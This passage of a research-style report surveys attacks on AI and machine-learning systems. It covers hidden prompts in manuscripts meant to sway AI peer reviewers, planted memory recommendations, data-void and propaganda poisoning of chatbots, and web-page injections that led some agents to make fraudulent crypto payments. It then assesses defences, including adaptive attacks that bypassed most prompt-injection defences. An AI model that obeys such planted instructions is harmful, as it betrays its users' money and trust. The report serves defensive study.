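Some people defended the hidden text as a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defense because the instructions consistently served the interests of the manuscripts' authors. An author who only wanted to catch a reviewer could have hidden an instruction to include an unusual word in the review, which would reveal the use of a chatbot without improving the score.

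The manuscripts show that authors tried to manipulate reviews, but not that anyone succeeded. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether such attacks work by using a wide range of models to generate about 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference. Very simple hidden instructions raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. However, many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without an attack, so for those models an attack could help fewer than five papers in 100. Those are presumably the weak papers whose authors have most to gain, but an editor should worry at least as much that these models recommend accepting almost every paper.

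*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested several types of attack on commercial models and varied the instructions given to the reviewing model. Its main experiments used 26 papers, and it acknowledges that some of the attacks were not very effective and that other papers might give different results. Both studies tested a model working alone. At most conferences, several people review each paper and another makes the decision, so an attack on one review would affect the decision less than it affects that review's score.

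The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in July 2025 by declaring that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. In 2026, ICML hid its own instructions in submitted manuscripts to make chatbots insert particular phrases into their reviews. The phrases exposed reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway, and ICML rejected hundreds of papers by these reviewers. The test is stronger evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews than the 18 manuscripts are, because the reviewers chose their own tools and didn't know they were being tested.

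Like the authors, some job applicants hide prompts, in their case in résumés. Walsh cites an analysis that found them in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, or roughly 2,000.

### Recommendations planted by companies

Microsoft (2026) described how companies try to plant recommendations in their customers' AI assistants. A company puts a button on its website that offers an AI summary of the page. When a visitor clicks it, the visitor's own assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button and asks what to buy.

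Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The technique is easy to copy because a website owner can add the button by installing a free plugin.

These findings come from actual use, so we know companies are attempting this, but not whether it works. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anybody bought anything as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in Copilot, its own assistant. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is invented. Microsoft also sells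 the email security software it suggests for finding the links, though this doesn't make the count wrong.

A company can also influence answers without access to anyone's memory. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned retrieval in data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable material online. In its example, somebody praises a fictional children's supplement in a parents' forum, a parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe, and the chatbot can find only the seller's pages.

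The researchers created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from the planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a link to the page. The figure was 42.3% for sites that search engines index automatically or that the researchers had submitted for indexing. If the test used its three levels of visibility equally often, material from new sites that were not submitted appeared in only about 8% of answers. Material on a cheap new website is therefore unlikely to appear unless the owner takes steps to get the site indexed.

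The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone reduced the success rate only slightly, and the rate didn't differ much between chatbots. But Guerra and colleagues assumed somebody had already persuaded the user to ask about the exact term. They also counted an answer as a success for the attacker even if it warned the user. The 31% can't be applied to questions about an ordinary product with hundreds of independent reviews, where one page competes with all the others.

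The page features that help a company get cited make the problem harder. Guerra and colleagues identified five from earlier work: correct technical terms, an early summary, citations, statistics and safety guidance. An honest expert would include all five. A chatbot that favours them rewards signs of quality that a dishonest seller can copy with almost no effort.

Hidden instructions can do more harm when an assistant can act as well as advise. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published a search of the public web for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the instructions were pranks, but Forcepoint found some that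 gave complete details of a payment for an assistant to make. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. As with the manuscripts, the searches counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded.

Another security company, Zscaler, found real websites with hidden instructions designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency, then tested 26 models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted a fake website only when they had no trusted source to compare it with. A company that lets an agent spend money needs to know the result for its own model, because the average of 15% is a poor estimate for nearly every model tested.

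### The Pravda network

The most disputed case comes from politics. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name, is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced its administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspects that the articles are meant for AI. Its researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

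NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the case famous. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked directly to the network's false stories.

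The 33% figure is a poor estimate of what an ordinary official would encounter. A third of the prompts came from the would-be propagandist, and some of these included instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. A chatbot that repeats a claim may not have got it from the network, which copies its material from Russian state media and other sources that the chatbot could find directly.

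*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test from April 2025. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, including four of those 21. But about a third of the other 30 answers that cited the network presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader who doesn't know what the network is.

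Alyukov and colleagues then looked at which prompts led chatbots to cite the network. Three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had already debunked. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed obscure stories that only the network had covered, with specific names and places. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the citations, and the obscure stories produced the other 20. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because nothing better is available, not because Russia has successfully groomed them.

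The pattern is suggestive, but the 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The title also presents two explanations as alternatives, though both can be true. A data void explains why a search returns a propaganda page, but not why somebody put the page there. Anyone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to write about topics that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare treats both gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding as causes, which seems right.

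Their evidence against poisoned *training* is more convincing. If millions of articles had changed what the models learned, the effect should also appear in answers to broader questions. Some developers also exclude this material from training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a European language model whose makers removed the network's domains from its training data. A cleaner test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with web search turned off. If it still repeated the false claims, they would have to come from the model itself.

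There is now better evidence of intent, though it concerns a different organisation. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. These plans show what the agency hoped to do, and a contractor has an interest in promising its client impressive results, so they are weak evidence of what it achieved.

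### Why the audits disagree

Later tests have produced very different numbers:

| Test | Answers | False or contested claims | Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 450 | 34% repeated the claim | 12% linked to the Pravda network |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% supported the claim | 8% cited the Pravda network |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 300 | Not measured | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources |
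| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully | Similar to search engines |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim | Not reported |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim | Not comparable |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. They cited Russian state-linked sources in response to 11% of neutral questions and 24% of requests for material to support a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in only two of 30 queries, although the network's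 German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful comparison for an official deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, because it also tested ordinary web search. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared since December 2025. The chatbots fully debunked about three quarters of the falsehoods, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair, but the same objection applies to every test in the table.

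Demos, a British think tank, studied how language models respond to claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or reinforced these claims, and 52% explicitly refuted them. Another 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their source, which a reader would find harder to spot than an outright falsehood.

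The highest figure comes from a test of data voids alone. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large to questions about contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, but often attributed it to a source or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. One question was about Russia's claim in July 2026 that it had captured a village called Volnoye. The models probably found this claim by searching, since it was likely too recent to be in their training data.

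Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from "no evidence" to a plain statement that Russia had taken the village. An analyst who asked only once would have had no sign that the next answer might be the opposite.

GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, though, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but the result fits with what happened to Microsoft's Copilot. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025, it cited the network's social media posts instead.

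Blocking a site also leaves the data void in place. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that chatbots give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce. A government may therefore protect chatbot users better by promptly publishing a clear account of a disputed event than by banning more websites, at least for claims it hears about in time.

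## Which defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Defences against attacks on machine learning often stop one attack but not a close variant, as happened when Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often but gives no guarantee. A certified defence comes with a proof that holds only up to a stated size of change or number of bad records. A detector leaves the model unchanged and flags inputs that look suspicious.

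### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss after the most damaging change that the attacker can make:

choose θ to minimise E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the maximum runs over every change δ within the attacker's budget. The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is the trainer's. In practice, training repeats these steps:

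1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD against the current model to find a damaging change to each example.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move to the next batch and run PGD again, because the model has changed.

For a forecast that is a weighted sum, the attacker's problem has an exact answer. The largest shift is ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so

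worst squared error = (size of the clean error + ε × Σ|wᵢ|)²

Suppose the grid operator's earlier model, whose forecast an attacker can shift by 24 megawatts, is usually wrong by 15 megawatts on unaltered data. A second model is usually wrong by 20, but its weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the same attacker can shift its forecast by only 10. Ordinary training selects the first model, because its squared error is 225 and the second model's is 400. Adversarial training selects the second, because its worst squared error is (20 + 10)² = 900 and the first model's is (15 + 24)² = 1,521. By using the second model, the operator gets slightly worse forecasts every day but a smaller error in the worst case.

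A neural network has no such formula, and PGD finds a bad change without proving it is the worst. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered closely with no outliers. They concluded, on good experimental evidence but without a proof, that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand other attacks that use gradients.

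Training a network against a one-step attack to save on computing can ruin the defence. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained against the one-step FGSM attack on the CIFAR-10 images. With a budget of 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, it still classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. It had learned to resist the one-step attack but no stronger one, so a buyer who tested it with FGSM alone could have thought it secure.

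AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was the stronger test in this case. The choice of test also matters when training doesn't collapse. An improved one-step method scored 51.3% against 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% against AutoAttack.

### The price in computing and accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that using the usual ten-step attack in training makes each training step take nine times as much computation. A utility that retrains its forecasting model in an hour each night would need nine hours. Their best model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% in 2017, against the strongest attacks they tried.

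More computing won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 top-end chips about 3,000 years.

Some of the model's remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. In a small test, people's answers matched the original labels for only about 90% of the attacked images, because some of the changes had made those labels wrong. For example, an image of a horse no longer looked like one. Adversarial training assumes that the right answer stays the same for every change within the budget. This is a more serious problem for a lender, since an applicant who really has paid off a debt should get a different answer.

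*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model for each set of images. The last column is an average over all defended models for which Bunzel had a figure for the same network design without the defence.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Best undefended model, unaltered | Average loss for the same design |
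|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel emphasises the gap between defended models and the best undefended ones, but that gap partly reflects newer designs. The last column is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to the defence. A model that drops 8 points, from 96% to 88%, makes three times as many mistakes, even when nobody attacks it.

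These are the leading results on the ranking, but its newest model dates from 2024. All three leading models combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small departures of a trained network's internal features from their average, so that small changes to the image have less effect. Its inventors also adapted PGD to attack it. The adapted attack did more damage than ordinary PGD, but they report that a significant part of the improvement remained. They ran this test on a much smaller network than the leading models, and a defence is better tested by people who didn't invent it.

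These percentages all concern images, so a utility can't apply them to its own forecasts. *Detect, Repair and Audit* warns that adversarial training takes a lot of computation for large forecasting models and may protect them only against the attacks used in training.

### A proof from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer:

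g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Then no change to x smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64

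The proof considers the most vulnerable of all the classifiers that give the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's push. The boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre for 90% of a bell curve to lie on the correct side. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the distance is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. A push of 0.64 moves the centre onto the boundary and splits the vote evenly. Every other classifier with the same 90% can withstand at least that much. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a looser guarantee from differential privacy.

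The proof covers every change smaller than R, even if the attacker has the model and knows σ.

The defender can't calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they have to estimate it cautiously from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, this gives a radius of 1.23. Each prediction made this way requires running the model 1,000 times.

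Raising σ increases the radius for a given pA, but more noise also hides more of the input. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correct and safe from changes smaller than 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. For a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. A change of size 1 can move one pixel value from one extreme to the other, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

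### What a radius of 0.64 means for a forecast or a loan

The radius limits the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is measured in the same units as the noise. If the grid operator rescales its readings so that one unit is 100 megawatts, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 64 megawatts to one reading, or 13 megawatts to each of 24 readings.

The earlier attack, which changed 24 readings by 10 megawatts each, has a size of 0.1 × √24 = 0.49, so the certificate covers it. If the model used a week of readings, changing each one by 10 megawatts would give a size of 0.1 × √168 = 1.30, which is outside the radius. Changing three readings by 50 megawatts each would also be outside the radius, with a size of 0.87.

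The certificate applies to a choice between classes, such as whether to issue a shortage warning. For a number, the operator can use a later result that Cohen and colleagues mention. If the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the noise is m, an attack of size d can move that average no further than

from Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − d/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + d/σ)

Suppose the operator's model always forecasts between 800 and 1,200 megawatts, and its average forecast is 1,000, so m = 0.5. By the formula, an attack of size 0.49 could move the forecast anywhere between 865 and 1,135 megawatts. This guarantee is valid but not useful for an operator whose weighted sum can move by only 24 megawatts under the same attack. The formula assumes almost nothing about the model, so it must allow for very sensitive ones.

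The method suits a loan form less well. If one unit of income is $20,000 and everything else on the form is true, the certificate covers an applicant who overstates their income by up to $12,800, but not one who overstates it by $30,000. Gaussian noise also makes no sense for entries such as the purpose of the loan. And a certified decision is stable but not necessarily correct, so a lender can certify its approval of a bad loan.

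### Limiting the damage from bad records

None of this protects the training data. In trimmed regression, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, the trainer estimates how many bad records there could be, say p, and then:

1. Fits a model to part of the data.
2. Calculates the error on every record.
3. Drops the p records with the largest errors and fits the model to the rest.
4. Repeats steps 2 and 3 until the same records keep dropping out.

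When the earlier straight line through the origin is fitted to 100 honest records at (1, 1) and one bad record at (10, −10), its slope is 0. It misses each honest record by 1 and the bad one by 10, so the trainer drops the bad record and recovers the correct slope of 1.

An attacker who knows the method can choose a more extreme record. A record at (1,000, −1,000) pulls the slope to almost −1, so the line misses the bad record by 0.2 and each honest one by 2. Starting from that line, the trainer would drop an honest record and keep the bad one. Starting from a random subset helps only if the subset excludes the bad record. A limit on x prevents this attack, so trimming works best after a range check.

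The estimate of p matters too. If an attacker plants twelve copies of (3, −3) and the trainer drops only five records, the remaining seven keep the slope at about 0.23. Setting p too high discards unusual records from honest people, who may be the borrowers a lender most needs to learn about.

Trimming doesn't stop the backdoor from the earlier example, because the model fits the planted record exactly. The fraud ring's repaid loans would also fit well.

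A different approach accepts that some bad records will get in and limits how much each one can do. Levine and Feizi proposed a version for deep networks in 2020. The lender divides its records into separate slices by a fixed rule based on each record's contents, trains one model on each slice, and lets the models vote. An added record goes into only one slice, so it can change at most one model. If that model switches sides, the leading answer loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. The decision is therefore safe from r added records as long as

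2r < votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for approval. Adding 19 bad records could at worst make the vote 51 to 49, and it takes 20 to force a tie. An attacker who can edit existing records can do more damage with each one, because an edit may move a record from one slice to another and so affect two models. In that case, approval still wins after any nine edits.

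Like randomised smoothing, this defence holds against an attacker who knows everything, including the rule for dividing the records. But it tolerates only a few poisoned records. The fraud ring in the earlier example took out fifty loans, far above the limit of nineteen. Withstanding the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed before the attack, and each would learn from only 0.2% of the text. Using more slices strengthens the guarantee but weakens each model, so the method suits a lender with millions of similar records better than a hospital with 1,400.

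*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to the training labels instead of the inputs. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who can change some labels, for example by marking defaulted loans as repaid, but can't change anything else in the training data.

### Detectors for energy forecasts

A utility that rents a forecasting model can't retrain it, but can check its inputs. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* describes a detector that relies on time-series language models accepting inputs of any length. The detector splits the readings into shorter series, for example by taking every second one, and has the model forecast from each. Genuine readings should give similar forecasts. An attacker tunes false readings to work together, so removing half of them should disrupt the pattern and make the forecasts differ. The operator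 sets the alarm threshold using genuine data alone, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

The researchers tested it on electricity transformer temperatures from China and on electricity consumption in northern Illinois and across Romania, mostly against the black-box attack by Liu and colleagues.

| Forecasting model | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
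| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9% | 0–1.9% |

These are good results, though some come from fewer than 70 attacked samples. White-box attacks did more damage to the forecasts, but the detector caught at least 99% of them in a test on one model and one dataset. About 30% of the missed attacks did no harm, but others did, including one that tripled the forecast's error. False alarms would be a practical problem. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, a rate of 3.9% means about 340 a year if the utility makes one forecast an hour.

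The paper has a section on adaptive attacks, but the attack it uses changes only 40% of the readings and was not designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew the detector would look for false readings that maximise

damage to the full forecast − λ × disagreement between the shorter forecasts

where λ sets how much weight to put on staying hidden. Anyone can download TimesFM and calculate the gradient of both terms. The researchers argue that the attacker can't predict which shorter series the defender will use. In one set-up, they count 63 ways to combine the comparisons between four of these series. That is too few to offer much protection, since an attacker could try to keep all four forecasts in agreement.

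Another weakness of Pearson correlation, the usual measure of similarity, is that it compares the shapes of two forecasts and ignores their levels. Two forecasts can differ by 10% throughout and still have a perfect correlation. The researchers also tried two measures that respond to the level, and these worked slightly better on the Illinois data. An operator worried about a trader who wants to raise the whole evening's forecast should use one of them.

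*Detect, Repair and Audit* describes a more elaborate system, in which six small models each examine one kind of evidence, such as the timing of the data or the statistics of the forecast, and a seventh decides whether to accept the input. The best version had an F1 score, which falls with missed attacks and false alarms, of between 0.92 and 1.00 across three datasets and two attacks. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector never scored above 0.32.

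When the system rejects an input, it tries to repair the input by smoothing out fast fluctuations, using a similar stretch of the same customer's past data as a guide. Repair removed 35% to 83% of the error in the input. The forecasts improved less with TimesFM, where repair removed only 9% to 45% of the damage. Repair was hardest during rare events, such as an unusual heat wave, when grid operators most need a reliable forecast. In these cases, the system found suitable past data for only 55% of the rejected inputs, and almost one repair in ten made the forecast worse.

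The researchers assume an attacker who knows how the system works but not its exact settings. However, they test the system with two existing attacks that don't take it into account, and they trained the detector on examples of both. The high scores therefore show that the detector recognises the kinds of attack it was trained on. An attacker might also exploit the response to an alarm. When repair isn't possible, the system assumes that demand will stay as it is, so someone who triggers a rejection just before the evening peak could make the forecast far too low.

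### Why so many published defences fell

Most defences against altered images had failed the same kind of testing years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by rounding the input or adding a random step. The model was still vulnerable, but PGD could no longer find the damaging changes. Athalye and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the random steps. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part, but adversarial training with PGD withstood their attacks.

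Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, although the defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No standard attack was enough for all thirteen, so the team had to work out what each defence relied on and design an attack against that.

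Work on defending language models has repeated earlier mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that propose an attack, measure how well it works, keep the best attempts and try again.

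| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra wording around the request | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
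| A hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden test. The attack made the model do a different task from the one its user had set. The model did this task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

The defences that had done best against fixed lists of attacks gave no better protection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Keeping MELON's design secret lowered attackers' success rate from 95% to 76%, which still leaves a company exposed to about three attacks in four.

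Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together found a successful attack in every case, while the automated search found one in 69% of cases. An automated test that finds no successful attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is safe.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they gave their search program the filters' confidence score for each attempt, which a real attacker may not see. These percentages therefore aren't the chance that an ordinary attacker will succeed. The table doesn't rank the defences either, because the researchers didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably include most of the hidden instructions that Google and Forcepoint found on the web.

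The results rule out relying on any of these defences alone where a single successful attack would do serious harm. They also suggest caution about the energy studies, because the detector in *Detect, Repair and Audit* was trained against a fixed set of attacks, and that approach failed for language models as it had for images.

### Safeguards around the model

An organisation can also limit what an attacker can access and the harm a wrong prediction can do. The main advantage of these measures is that they don't require the model to withstand every input. There is less evidence for them than for defences inside the model, and much of it is indirect.

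With signed data, each meter attaches to its readings a code that only the holder of its secret key can produce. A changed reading no longer matches its code, so signing stops an attacker who alters data between the meter and the model. It doesn't stop someone who tampers with the meter itself or with what it measures. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* cites weaknesses that let attackers falsify the measurements of solar inverters in real installations. The signature on such a reading would still be valid, as it would be if someone heated a thermometer to raise its reading. The system in *Detect, Repair and Audit* stores a fingerprint, or hash, of every set of readings it receives, along with the resulting forecast. Investigators can later show what data the model used, but not whether the data were true.

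Comparing independent sources can help expose false readings that are properly signed. If a batch of household meters reports 10 megawatts more than the homes are using, the meter at the local substation won't show the increase. The attacker has to corrupt the substation meter too, and different people may control it. The comparison doesn't help if the sources share an origin, as when ten websites copy one press release.

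Limits on queries slow down attacks that work by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues mention one common attack on language models that uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512), which would take more than eight months at 1,000 queries a day. However, an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy or spread the queries over many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. A limit also does little to protect a simple model that an outsider can copy with 41 queries.

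A simple second model can give a guarantee that the main model can't. Suppose the operator runs the weighted sum alongside a neural network and calls an engineer whenever the two forecasts differ by more than 60 megawatts. If the weighted sum is never wrong by more than 40 megawatts on honest data, and an attacker can shift it by at most 24, then

largest error without an alarm = 60 + 40 + 24 = 124 megawatts

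This holds even if the attacker knows both models and the threshold, as long as no reading changes by more than 10 megawatts. An error of 124 megawatts is still large, but the operator can hold enough reserve power to cover it. A less careful attacker will probably trigger the alarm sooner, since attacks designed for one forecasting model did less damage to others in tests by Su and colleagues. The drawback of this defence is that it raises false alarms on days when the neural network is right and the weighted sum is wrong.

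The equivalent for a language model is to restrict what it can do after it has read untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the actions using only the user's request, and a second model, which can't take actions, reads the outside documents. A hidden instruction in a document then can't add a payment to the plan. It can still distort an answer, so this design would protect the procurement officer's bank account better than the ranking of the bids.

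Human review is the safeguard organisations mention most readily, but its value depends on what information the reviewer has. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people misjudged about a tenth of the attacked images. An engineer who sees only falsified readings has no better information than the model, and needs a second source, such as a phone call to the substation.

Reviewers also need a manageable number of cases. *Detect, Repair and Audit* tested an AI agent that searches equipment logs for attacks and must cite the exact log lines before a person sees its report. In simulated data covering 30 days, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms, or one every six days, which is a reasonable workload. A set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alarms. When a quarter of the log was missing, the agent found about two thirds of the attacks. The test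 didn't measure whether people made the right decision after reading the reports, and it didn't include logs in which the attacker had hidden instructions for the agent.

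## How likely is an attack, and how much protection is worth buying?

Robust models, second sensors and human reviewers cost money every year, whether or not anyone attacks. To decide how much to spend on them, an organisation needs to know how often attacks happen, but there is little evidence on that.

### What practitioners report

A team at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). Ten named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, six named model theft, and only two named adversarial examples. These answers reflect what people feared, and one famous case may have influenced them. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and a financial firm in the study mentioned Tay. Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were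 ready to assign staff to the problem. Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

Later studies asked about incidents. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports evidence of semi-automated fraud from 15 interviews at European start-ups. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Most of the 24 described something else, or gave too little detail to tell:

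| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other computer attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
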